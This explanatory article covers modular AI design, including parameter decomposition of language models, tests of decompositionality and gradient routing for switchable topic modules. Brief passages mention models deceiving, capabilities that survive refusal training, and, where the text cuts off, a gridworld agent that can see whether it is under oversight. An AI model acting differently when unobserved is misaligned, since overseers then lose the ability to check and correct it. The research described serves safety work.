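# Modular AI systems: can swappable, separately testable components be designed in from the start of training?

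## What a swappable component is, and why one would want it

A modular AI system has parts with separate jobs, so that engineers can test one part alone and replace it without rebuilding the rest. Most complex machines are built this way, but neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, usually aren't. Developers train a network as one piece, and researchers search it for parts afterwards. Researchers who work on modularity study how far that search can succeed, and whether developers could build the parts in from the start of training.

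Separate parts make a desktop computer easier to test and repair. If it won't switch on, a technician can unplug the power supply and measure its voltages on a bench, because a published standard specifies the voltage each wire should carry. If the 12-volt wire carries 7 volts, the power supply is faulty. Any other power supply built to the same standard can replace it, and nobody has to redesign the processor or know how the new power supply works inside.

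Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) calls systems of this kind nearly decomposable, because their parts interact weakly with each other compared with what goes on inside each part. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions into cubicles. After a few hours the cubicles in a room are all at the same temperature, but the rooms take days to even out, so one thermometer per room is enough. Simon thought such systems were common in nature but very rare among all conceivable systems, so we can't assume that a new kind of machine will be nearly decomposable.

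The software engineer David Parnas (1972) showed in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* that it also matters where one divides a program. He divided the same small indexing program in two ways. In the first, each processing step was a module, and all the modules relied on the format in which the program stored its text, so changing the format meant changing every module. In the second, each module hid one design decision from the others, which he called information hiding, and the same change affected only one module. Parnas added that the two versions could be identical once assembled into running code, because the division existed in the documents and work assignments that people used to build and change the program. A trained neural network has no such documents and exists only in its running form, as a very long list of numbers.

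### The machinery

Those numbers are the network's *weights*, by which it multiplies its inputs. They stay fixed once training ends. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token.

Training needs a score for how bad the predictions are, the *loss*. For a language model this is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, a *p* of 0.5 costs about 0.7 and a *p* of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The *gradient* has one entry for every weight: the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone went up slightly. Training repeats one small step many times over,

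*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *w* is a weight, *L* the loss and η a small step size. The rule has no term for parts or jobs. A page about viruses and a page about cookery can both move the same weight, if that lowers the loss on each.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. For every token the transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, whose length stays the same all the way up the stack. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, typically earlier ones, through several attention heads that work side by side. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") processes each token separately through a wide row of units called neurons. Both blocks read the stream and add their result to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer does this to the stream *x*:

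*x* ← *x* + Attention(*x*), then *x* ← *x* + MLP(*x*).

Because a block only adds to a running total, a researcher can remove its contribution and still run the rest of the model. Switching a component off, fully or partly, to see what changes is called *ablation*. The researcher can set the added numbers to zero, shrink them, or replace them with their average. A drawback of adding is that later blocks receive only the total, with no record of what each block contributed.

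Parts are also harder to find if the *superposition* hypothesis is correct. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the hypothesis that a network can store more features (properties of the input, such as "this sentence is in French") than its activations have dimensions. It would do this by representing each feature as a pattern across many numbers and overlapping the patterns, which works as long as each feature is rarely active.

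### Four properties that come apart

A *component* is any part of an AI system that one can single out and that has some job of its own, whether developers built it in or researchers found it later. A *module* is a component whose place in the architecture developers fix before training. To be as swappable as the power supply, a component needs four properties:

1. Known location: one can point to the weights or activations that make it up.
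2. Defined job: one can state what it does without describing the whole network.
3. Meaningful separate test: there is a right answer to hold the part to, and passing says something about how the part will behave in place.
4. Replacement: a different part can take over, and nobody has to retrain the rest.

The power supply has all four properties, which makes it easy to treat them as one. A part of a neural network can have a known location without having any of the other properties.

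A single neuron is easy to locate, but researchers have found that many neurons are "polysemantic", as Sharkey and colleagues recount. The same neuron might respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Attention heads have the same problem, and whole layers seem too coarse to be natural units. A component with a distinct function may therefore be located somewhere less obvious than a single neuron. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) investigates whether rotating the activations into new coordinates reveals modular structure that is absent from the native ones. In *Position*, a paper on treating trained weights as a kind of data, Wang, Wang and Wang (2026) cite evidence that particular skills belong to limited sets of weights, but they warn that the boundaries of these sets are neither smooth nor local in the raw list of weights.

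A separate test can also fail because a component may have no correct output of its own. Suppose two blocks write to the same place in the residual stream, later layers use only the sum, and the sum should be 2. One block adds 5 and the other adds −3, but another training run might have settled on 7 and −5, which works just as well. Measuring an output of 5 from the first block alone therefore doesn't show whether that block is working correctly.

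Replacing a component is harder still, because the new one must also give its output in the form the next component uses. Suppose two small networks forecast rain, and the first half of each computes temperature and humidity. Network A's first half outputs them as (temperature, humidity), and network B's as (humidity, temperature). The second half of each network reads them in the matching order, so both networks give identical forecasts. Each first half has a known location and a clear job, and one can test it against a thermometer and a hygrometer. But if A's first half is connected to B's second half, the temperature is read as humidity and the humidity as temperature, and the forecast is nonsense. Real networks can be reordered in the same way on a large scale. Wang and colleagues note that one can reorder the hidden units of a layer and get numerically different weights that compute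 the same function.

The forecast failed at the *interface*, meaning the signals one component passes to another and the form in which the receiver needs them. *Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) defines exactly what an interface requires. For each meaning a signal can carry, a published specification defines a set of valid signals. The sender must always produce a signal from the right set, and the receiver must give the correct output for *every* signal in that set, on every follow-up task the specification allows. If both conditions hold, any sender works with any receiver, including ones that nobody has trained yet.

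This standard is demanding, and Bagheri's own experiments do not establish that any network fully meets it. They do support the weaker point that networks can do equally well on their own tasks and still fail to exchange signals. Training the networks towards a shared published meaning allowed substantial direct exchange. The experiments were small. The main retrieval task had 192 cases and used transformers with two blocks and a residual stream 16 numbers wide.

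### Topics, functions and dispositions

Components also differ in what they hold. A *topic component* holds knowledge of a subject. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small extra MLPs to a transformer's layers, with one set each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They trained the network so that knowledge of each subject collected in its own set, or module. With the virology module off, the network predicted virology text about as poorly as a network trained without virology data.

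A *function component* performs an operation regardless of the text's subject, such as copying an earlier word when a character's name has to reappear later in a story. A *disposition component* holds a behavioral tendency, such as refusing some requests or flattering the user.

Topics, operations and dispositions require different evidence. For a topic such as virology, one can compare the loss on virology text with the module on and off. For an operation, one can write inputs with known answers. A disposition is visible only in behavior across many situations, and most test sets will miss a tendency that appears once in a million conversations.

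One piece of training text can also train several kinds of component at once. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from the interpretability research company Goodfire, describes a model trained on simple mathematics written in pirate slang. The model gets better at mathematics, but it also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. If training documents were sorted by subject, this text would be filed under mathematics, and the mathematics component would learn the pirate habit too. This is awkward for safety because many of the worries about advanced AI concern dispositions, while document labels usually give the topic.

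### Parts of a product and parts of a network

Modularity is routine one level up. Large programs consist of functions that exchange selected inputs and outputs, and the forum post *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AI's* points out that existing AI systems work the same way. A chatbot product might join a language model to a search engine and to a second model that screens the answers. These components exchange text or database records, which people can read and specify, so a developer can change the screening model without changing the language model.

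But the change doesn't extend inside the language model. Output filters and refusal training restrict what a model puts out, as Roland and colleagues observe, but they leave the underlying capability in place, and a determined user could still draw it out. Removing the capability means working on parts inside the network, where the signals are activations and no one has written a standard for them.

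### The case for wanting components

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, start from the fact that developers design a network's training process but not its capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues say that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces. The practical aims they list include monitoring a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, changing its internal mechanisms, and predicting what it will do in new situations. Testing from outside covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that people who cannot see how a model works inside cannot properly predict harmful behaviour such as deception, and so struggle to rule it out.

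The LessWrong post *Modularity and assembly* argues that modules would let engineers trace a problem to one place and hold the most safety-critical parts to stricter tests. It draws on *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow's study of disasters in complex technology. Perrow blamed hidden interactions between parts and tight coupling, where one failure spreads before an operator can step in. The post's best example is a small network for traffic signs. Confusing a yield sign with other triangular signs was dangerous, so the researchers split the triangle-detecting module's concept into triangles pointing up and triangles pointing down. The post also reports a suggestion from the AI researcher Richard Ngo that it might help to train agents to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehaviour collects in modules that engineers can then remove.

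The post argues mostly by analogy, and it acknowledges that dependencies between weights may prevent a clean separation, that outputs may get worse, and that modularity would not by itself give a system good aims. It also leaves a gap, because removing a bad module helps only if the bad tendency is confined to that module, which would still need to be shown.

Roland and colleagues suggest a narrower and more convincing use. Some of the knowledge needed to make vaccines is also needed to make biological weapons. A developer could train separate models with and without that knowledge, but each further combination of permitted subjects would need another training run. If virology is in its own module, the developer can train one model, leave the module on for a vetted laboratory and switch it off for the public.

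Goodfire wants to use components to steer training. If researchers know what the parts of a model mean, they can see which parts a training example would change, and have the model learn the mathematics in an example, say, without its pirate style. One objection is that a tool used to shape a model can no longer serve as an independent check on it. Goodfire acknowledges this tension and suggests training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. It also says that its current methods handle only relatively simple behaviours.

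### Two ways to get them

Researchers can train a network in the ordinary way and extract components afterwards. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into decomposing the network, describing what each piece does, and checking the description. One method is *parameter decomposition*, which splits the trained weights into a sum of simple parts. A major advantage of extraction is that it works on the networks people already use, but it may have to start over with every new one. *Internal interfaces are a high priority interpretability*, another forum post, gives the hypothetical example of someone reverse-engineering a series of programs whose internal structures all differ, so that finishing one barely helps with the next.

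The alternative is to build the components in, so that networks come "pre-carved", as Sharkey and colleagues put it. A developer can limit which weights a given training example may update (*gradient routing*), or use a *mixture of experts*, whose layers contain many small subnetworks, only a few of which run on each token. Others redesign the network's blocks so that people can read their computation directly. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) surveys and extends this work. Fixing a module's place in advance determines its location but does not guarantee any of the other three properties.

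In early 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that many attempts to make activations interpretable during training had reduced performance, and that superposition had returned anyway. The following year, Roland and colleagues trained a network containing four removable subjects, and it performed nearly as well on general text as an ordinary network.

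## Extracting components from a trained network

To extract components from a trained network, researchers need to look for units that are small enough to understand and separate enough to switch off without disrupting the rest of the network.

### Why the visible parts are poor units

Neurons, attention heads and layers are the natural candidates for components, since the architecture already separates them. But a single neuron, head or layer can do several unrelated jobs, as polysemantic neurons do, and one job can be spread over many of them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights behind this fact may belong to neurons scattered over several layers. A neuron-by-neuron description of the network would be accurate but far too long, and deleting one of those neurons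 could damage several jobs without fully removing any of them.

Many researchers therefore decompose the activations instead. They might find a direction in the residual stream that is active whenever the text is in French. This direction is useful for monitoring, but it is the result of a computation. It doesn't show which weights recognised the French or which later weights depend on it, so it doesn't give researchers a component they can remove and replace.

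A *transcoder* comes closer. It is a wide network, with few units active at a time, that researchers train to imitate an MLP block. They can inspect the imitation, but it isn't the original block. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the imitation has a different mathematical form, which makes it hard to turn findings about it into precise edits of the real weights, or to predict how the real network will behave on unfamiliar text. Larger transcoders also tend to split broad units into narrower ones. In the extreme, a transcoder could have one unit for every training example, making it a lookup table that reproduces the block's outputs without explaining how the block computes them.

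### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition avoids the imitation by splitting the trained weights themselves into parts, few of which matter for any one input. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. Braun and colleagues wrote the network's full list of weights as a sum of components, each a list of the same length. They trained the components to add up to the original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to reproduce the network's output with only a few of them in use. To choose those few for each input, APD estimated from gradients how much every component contributed and kept the *k* highest.

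APD recovered the known parts of three toy networks, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons. But each component took as much memory as the network itself, and the results were good only when the settings, including *k*, were within a narrow range. Nobody would know *k* in advance for a real model.

Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-length components with small pieces of single weight matrices. It also replaced the gradient estimates with random ablations, which removed the need to guess *k*. This method (SPD) handled harder networks than APD could, but still only toy ones. The first version to decompose a complete language model was adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Goodfire published in May 2026.

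### How the adversarial version works

VPD writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of pieces plus a remainder:

*W* = *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + … + *U*ₙ*V*ₙᵀ + Δ.

Each piece is a rank-one matrix defined by two vectors, *U* and *V*. It measures how strongly the input points along *V* and outputs *U* scaled by that amount. The remainder Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, so the pieces and Δ always sum to exactly *W*. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

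Take the matrix diag(2, 3), which doubles the first of two numbers and triples the second. It splits into two pieces with no remainder:

- piece A turns (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (2*x*₁, 0);
- piece B turns (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (0, 3*x*₂).

For the input (1, 0), the whole matrix gives (2, 0), and so does piece A alone. Piece B contributes nothing, so the output is the same whether B is switched off, halved or left on. For the input (1, 1), the right answer is (2, 3), which needs both pieces.

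VPD expresses this with a number *g* between 0 and 1, the *causal importance* of a piece for a particular token. Removing the piece, fully or partly, leaves the model's output unchanged if *g* is 0, but not if *g* is 1. On the input (1, 0), piece A has a *g* of 1 and piece B a *g* of 0. Measuring *g* directly would take far too many runs, so a second neural network learns to predict it from the activations of the first.

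The method checks these predictions by multiplying each piece by a mask *m* between *g* and 1 and running the model with the altered weights. A piece with a *g* of 1 stays at full strength, while a piece with a *g* of 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on. The remainder always has a *g* of 0. In the example, the altered matrix for (1, 0) is diag(2, 3*m*), and the output is (2, 0) for any *m*.

Switching off every piece with a *g* of 0 at the same time can miss pieces that matter, though it would be a simpler test. Suppose the rest of a network gives a token a score of 7, piece P adds 5 and piece Q adds −5. The total is 7 with or without the pair, so neither piece seems to matter. But removing only P gives 2, and removing only Q gives 12. An engineer who replaced P, thinking it had no effect, would change the model's answers.

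Varying the masks separately exposes the pair, because the score becomes 7 + 5*m*ₚ − 5*m*_Q, which can be anything from 2 to 12. There are far too many combinations of masks to try them all. SPD drew masks at random, and random errors largely cancel. If a hundred pairs of pieces each contribute +0.05 and −0.05, random masks typically move the score by about 0.2, but the worst combination moves it by 5. VPD therefore also uses *adversarial ablation*, which searches for bad combinations by adjusting the masks of the supposedly unimportant pieces in whatever direction increases the error.

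Separate masks also rule out a lookup table, in which each training text has its own piece that gives the right output for that text and is marked as unimportant everywhere else. Switching off all the other pieces at once would leave a perfect result. But when the masks turn some of them partly back on, their outputs add up and make the result wrong.

The complete training loss has five terms:

1. *Adversarial reconstruction* compares the original model's output with the altered model's output under the worst masks that the search finds.
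2. *Stochastic reconstruction* makes the same comparison under random masks.
3. *Importance minimality* adds up *g*^*p* over all pieces, with *p* above 0, and so pushes *g* towards 0. Without it, the second network could predict a *g* of 1 for everything, and no piece would ever face a test.
4. *Frequency minimality* charges extra for pieces that many tokens use.
5. The *remainder penalty* keeps Δ small, so that the weights end up in the pieces.

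Both comparisons use the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they are identical.

The frequency term is there because two unrelated operations can sometimes share one rank-one piece. Suppose a shared piece has a *g* of 1 on eight tokens, and separate pieces would each have a *g* of 1 on four. The importance-minimality penalty is 8 either way. The frequency term multiplies each piece's penalty by log₂(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of tokens that use it. The penalty is then 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25, for the shared piece and 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 19, for the two separate pieces, so training favours the split. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen pieces that performed two unrelated operations, and they say this penalty worked well enough, though they aren't confident it is the best choice.

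### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on ordinary text, then decomposed its 24 internal weight matrices into pieces. They allowed for up to 38,912 pieces, and the method used about 10,000. Of those, an average of 205 (2.1%) mattered for any one token.

The next test is how well the model runs on those pieces alone. Raw loss is hard to interpret, so it is converted into a *compute ratio*, the share of a baseline's training compute needed to reach the same loss. Here the baseline is the original network, and all the other rows leave out the remainder.

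| Weights in use | Loss | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Pieces under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with *g* above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with *g* above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

When the model keeps only the pieces with some importance, its loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94. The original network had reached that loss after 12% of its training, so much of what it learned in the other 88% is missing. The result is still respectable for the field. The only comparable figure that Bushnaq and colleagues know of is about 10%, for a method that replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4, and the comparison assumes that training was about equally efficient for both models.

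The decomposition does worse under adversarial ablation. After 20 steps of searching for bad masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and the model still wrote text that wasn't entirely nonsense. The divergence was 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, by which point the outputs had almost nothing in common. The search can weaken a piece only as far as the method rates it unimportant, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces do matter. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every possible search, because a long enough one can exploit harmless noise in unused parts of the network. But they can't say how much robustness is enough, and they expect that much more is achievable.

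VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders for a given number of active components. However, VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually train on one layer at a time. When the researchers matched the training objectives, VPD's advantage disappeared, although it did better than transcoders when scored on an objective it hadn't trained on. Its advantage on splitting seems more robust. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports runs with between half and four times as many available components as the main run. The number in use stayed about the same, while larger transcoders kept producing more units.

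The researchers also asked a language model to pick out the odd example from a set of texts that activated the same piece. This is easier if the piece has a consistent function. VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer when the researchers ignored pieces with a *g* below 0.1.

A small set of components can be misleading. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six components that could make this prediction by themselves. Four carry the information that "princess" is female forward to the next word, and two respond to "lost" and raise the probability of a pronoun. With only these six in use, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, so they seem to do better than the full model. But when the researchers let an adversarial search adjust the masks on all the other components, the probability fell below 0.0005,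 because the six raise the probability of "her" without suppressing the components that favour other words. A set of 150 components, which the researchers chose using adversarial masks, kept the probability at 0.443.

They repeated the exercise with "The prince lost his crown". The pieces that carry the prince's gender forward were less specific and also responded in some female contexts. When they ran the princess sentence using only the six pieces from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

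### Jobs that cross attention heads

In an attention block, each token has a *query*, and each token it can attend to has a *key*. The better the two match, the more information moves from the second token to the first. Each head does this separately with its own part of the weight matrices, so researchers usually study attention one head at a time.

In the second layer of this model, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query piece and one key piece, each used on more than 96% of tokens, that together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads, so labeling that one head "the previous-token head" would leave out part of the mechanism. Removing that query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect.

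The head also attends to the most recent boundary in the text, because the same query piece pairs with a second key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Like the first pair, this pair operates across most of the heads. Removing the "previous-token head" would therefore leave some previous-token behaviour in place and damage other behaviour.

Some jobs are less spread out. A pair of pieces that links "it" to verbs such as "is" and "seems" sits mainly in two heads. The pair is rather crude and often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. An engineer would probably have designed something better, but VPD finds the part the network actually has, including its faults.

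### Editing one piece by hand

If a component has the job researchers think it has, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as :) and ;). They found a component in the third layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, but not usually to the same character elsewhere. They left its read direction alone and replaced its write direction with one that raises the probability of the letter "o". The edited model tended to turn emoticons into the surprised face, :o.

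The edit worked, but it also changed predictions for other tokens. The researchers measured these side effects within 20 tokens of each emoticon and across the whole dataset. For comparison, they used LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, to train a small correction to the same weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects than the hand edit near emoticons, but more across the dataset. With 947 examples, it caused fewer on both measures.

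Ordinary fine-tuning outperformed the hand edit when it had enough examples. The advantage of the hand edit is that someone can explain what they changed and why. The researchers chose emoticons because a few pieces of the model seemed to handle nothing else, so they call the example cherry-picked. They also had to decompose the entire model before they could edit one piece of it.

### Decomposing only what one needs

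Someone studying how a model handles one programming language may not need the other 10,000 components. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method for extracting only the components that matter for chosen texts.

Running VPD on those texts alone doesn't work well. The resulting pieces are correct for the kinds of activation that the texts produce, but they can take any values in directions the texts never use, so removing one can have unpredictable effects on everything else. Vigouroux and Sharkey solve this by training on two streams of text at once. On the chosen texts, the search can weaken the remainder Δ, so the pieces have to perform the computation themselves. On general text, Δ stays fully on, and any computation that the chosen texts never use moves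 into it.

They tested this on the same four-layer model with CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The method found 1,638 pieces, using about 7% of the computation the full decomposition needed. A model made of only these pieces predicted CSS much as the original did, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language they tried, the divergence was 2 or more, and the model often repeated a single word, such as "the" in English or "count" in Python.

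The 1,638 pieces that work on CSS are harder to remove than to isolate, because many also work on other text and deleting them all would damage the rest of the model. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead looked for pieces that are often active on CSS and rarely on anything else. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing pieces like this one made the model's predictions worse for CSS and left those for other languages unchanged. This result shows that some of the model's CSS machinery is separate, but not that all of its knowledge of CSS is.

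Vigouroux and Sharkey's cleanest edit was on a larger model, with 12 layers. The model had memorised "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", which Python programmers nearly always write in that form. The researchers rescaled and swapped the write directions of two pairs of pieces, and the model then completed the lines with "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas. Most other predictions barely changed, including "np" and "pd" in unrelated places. The pieces had not been trained for such a swap, so its success is good evidence that they correspond to real mechanisms in the model. But these are short, fixed phrases, and the researchers expect facts about the world to be much harder to edit.

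### What limits the method

The most obvious limit is the amount of compute required. The largest language model that anyone had fully decomposed by mid-2026 had 67 million parameters, and Vigouroux and Sharkey say that decomposing the largest commercial models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude. Targeted decomposition takes less compute, but their 12-layer model is only about the size of the smallest GPT-2, from 2019.

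The choice of data also affects which pieces come out. The matrix diag(2, 3) has another exact split:

- piece C turns (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (*x*₁ + *x*₂) × (1, 1.5);
- piece D turns (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (*x*₁ − *x*₂) × (1, −1.5).

If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the original pieces A and B are better, because each input needs only one of them but would need both C and D. If the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), C and D are better for the same reason, so the best way to split the same matrix depends on its inputs. Something similar happens in language models. The numpy and pandas phrases use 1,708 pieces of the full decomposition, while a targeted decomposition of the same model covers them with 77. The targeted method can merge two pieces into one when they are always active together on the chosen texts.

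Even with the same data, two runs from different random starting points don't give the same pieces. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the closest matches between two full decompositions had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means an identical direction and 0 an unrelated one. Some of this variation is harmless. A query and a key can both rotate and still match each other. If a mechanism needs several rank-one pieces, only their sum matters, and there may be many equally good ways to divide it. But an engineer can't treat an individual piece as a standard part, because another engineer who decomposed the same network might not find it.

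The method could not work on a network where every part is active on every input, because minimality favours one split over another only when some pieces can be idle some of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that typical networks don't use all their parts at once. Their figure of 205 pieces per token supports this, but it isn't independent evidence, since they trained the decomposition to make that number small and the reduced model lost a good deal of accuracy.

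A network may also contain several mechanisms for the same task. The decomposition can reproduce the output with only some of them, so it may leave the others in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy network with two copies of one mechanism, and their method missed many of the duplicated pieces. They found early signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. Missed mechanisms can make a capability harder to remove, because they can compensate for the ones that were removed (*self-repair*).

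### Testing whether a network comes apart at all

These methods assume that a trained network has separable parts. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) treat this assumption as something to test. They propose a definition of decompositionality for classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes.

Their definition focuses on the *decision boundary*, the set of inputs where a tiny change can switch the network's answer from one class to another. Two networks can have almost the same test accuracy and still draw this boundary in different places. Requiring identical behaviour on every possible input would be too strict, and impossible to check. Lee and colleagues therefore require a network's components to meet three conditions:

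- Combined, they disagree with the original network on at most a share ε of the inputs within a distance τ of the boundary.
- Any two of them overlap by at most γ, where overlap means the number of units they share divided by the number that either one uses.
- Each uses at most a share 1 − η of the original network's units.

If one component uses units 1 to 60 of a 100-unit network and another uses units 41 to 100, they share 20 of the 100 units, so their overlap is 0.2. Each is 60% of the size of the original network. Without the conditions on overlap and size, several full copies of the network would count as components.

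To apply the definition, Lee and colleagues make one component for each class. They generate inputs very close to the boundary by taking two inputs with different answers and repeatedly halving the distance between them. Then they search for units that each component doesn't need and remove them, leaving the remaining weights unchanged. They report that language transformers largely keep their boundaries after these units are removed, while image models often don't.

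This is encouraging for language models, but it covers only classification, which is much easier than generating text. The components also differ from those VPD is designed to find, because the researchers decide in advance that there will be one for each class. A network that fails this test could still be divided cleanly into components of some other kind.

The guarantee also has two problems. Lee and colleagues give a formula for how far their measured disagreement can be from the true value, with a margin that shrinks as the number of samples grows. But the formula counts every sample, while the measurement uses only those near the boundary, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. They also use the gap between the network's top two scores to measure nearness to the boundary, and their proof doesn't account for the difference between that gap and actual distance.

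### Discovery before design

Lee Sharkey, who worked on all four versions of parameter decomposition, favours finding a network's structure before interpreting it. Researchers often start with a task they can describe, such as completing a particular kind of sentence, and look for the parts that perform it. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that in targeted decomposition, the researcher supplies only a set of texts and works out what the parts do after the method has found them.

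A mixture of experts keeps its experts in separate matrices and has a router that chooses between them. Similarly, one can think of an ordinary weight matrix as many tiny experts that training has added together, and of parameter decomposition as an attempt to separate them. The comparison is limited because an ordinary network multiplies by the whole matrix every time. The network that predicts *g* resembles a router, but the researchers add it, and it plays no role in the original model.

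The argument for studying trained networks before designing modular ones is that language models solve problems with methods nobody knows how to write down. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that people need to understand these methods in terms of the network's weights before they can design whole networks with more of the qualities they want. Their results give this view some support, because a designer working from intuition would probably have given each attention head its own job, and the network they studied doesn't work that way.

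But the pieces researchers find may not be the ones a developer needs. One piece in the princess example responds to both female names and some scientific writing, and no simple name fits both. Many of the pieces that process CSS also process other text. If virology knowledge is mixed with the rest of biology in the same way, even a perfect decomposition would only describe the mixture, and a developer couldn't switch off virology without affecting other biology. The developer can instead try to separate virology from the rest during training. This doesn't require understanding how the network processes virology, as long as the developer can tell which documents are about it.

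## Assigning components by labelled training data

If a developer can tell which documents are about virology, the simplest way to keep the subject out of a model is to delete those documents before training. Researchers measure other ways of removing a capability against this method, called *data filtering*, because the model is never trained on the text. But it produces one model with a fixed set of subjects. *Gradient routing* keeps the documents in the training data and uses their labels to decide which weights each one can update. This concentrates the knowledge in weights that the developer chose in advance and can switch off.

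### Choosing which weights learn

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as a small change to ordinary training. In the *forward pass* of a training step, the network reads a text and predicts each next token. In the *backward pass*, the training program works back from the loss through the layers to find the gradient for every weight. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged and applies a *mask* to the backward pass.

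The gradient at a point *v* inside the network is a sum over the later points *u* that take input from it. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a number α, which the developer chooses for that connection and that training example:

gradient at *v* = Σ α · (gradient at *u*) · ∂*u*/∂*v*.

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 stops the gradient at that connection, so that example doesn't update the weights behind it through that path.

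Suppose a tiny network predicts a number by adding *c*, a weight in the shared part of the network, to *m*, a weight in the virology module. Both start at 1. The network is trained on a virology example whose right answer is 3, so the loss is (*c* + *m* − 3)². The gradient is −2 for both weights, and repeated small steps take both to 1.5. If the developer then switches off the module, the prediction is 1.5, so half of what the network learned from the example remains in the shared weight. If a mask blocks updates to *c*, only *m* changes, rising to 2. The network still predicts 3, but with the module off it predicts 1, the value of the shared weight before training on the example.

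The module in this example learned only what the shared weight didn't already supply. Similarly, a real virology module relies on the rest of the network for grammar and general knowledge, and it can't run by itself.

### Learning that spreads beyond the labels

One of the first tests used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then redraws the image from it. Cloud and colleagues trained one on handwritten digits with a code of 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, and penalized large code values. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but it drew nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Filtering couldn't have produced this split, because an autoencoder trained on only one group of digits still encodes the other group well enough to redraw it.

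In a language model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed a single token, "California", to the first number in the residual stream. After training, they looked for the tokens most closely tied to that number. "California" came first, but Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed, were also near the top.

Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. They think routing a few labelled examples creates features in the chosen place that also help with related, unlabelled text. Because the forward pass uses the whole network, those features leave less error on that text for other weights to correct. In the tiny network, once *m* is 2 and *c* is 1, a similar virology example without a label already gets the right prediction of 3. The loss is 0, so *c* doesn't change even though it isn't masked.

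Absorption matters because, with filtering, the whole model learns from any document the filter misses. The researchers compared the two methods on children's stories, where the material to remove was any story that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. When they labelled only some of those stories, routing removed more than filtering did, though it also made the model worse at the other stories. When they labelled all of them, filtering was more resistant to relearning.

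The separation was less clean in their largest test, where they routed 20 tokens such as "virus" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Ablating those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text but by 1.94 on general web text, so it had damaged the whole model. A little more training on general text repaired most of this damage. After the researchers had also retrained the model on two virology examples, its loss was 0.18 above the original on virology and 0.03 above it on general text. Nearly all of the virology gap remained when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation. Retraining on two examples is a weak attempt at recovery, though, and the model needed repair after the component was removed.

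### Routing a behaviour

Labels can also describe what a system did. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a five-by-five grid where two squares, DIAMOND and GHOST, end the episode. They wanted the agent to reach DIAMOND and avoid GHOST, but they could check which of the two it had reached only when that square was under oversight. The agent could see whether a square was under oversight.

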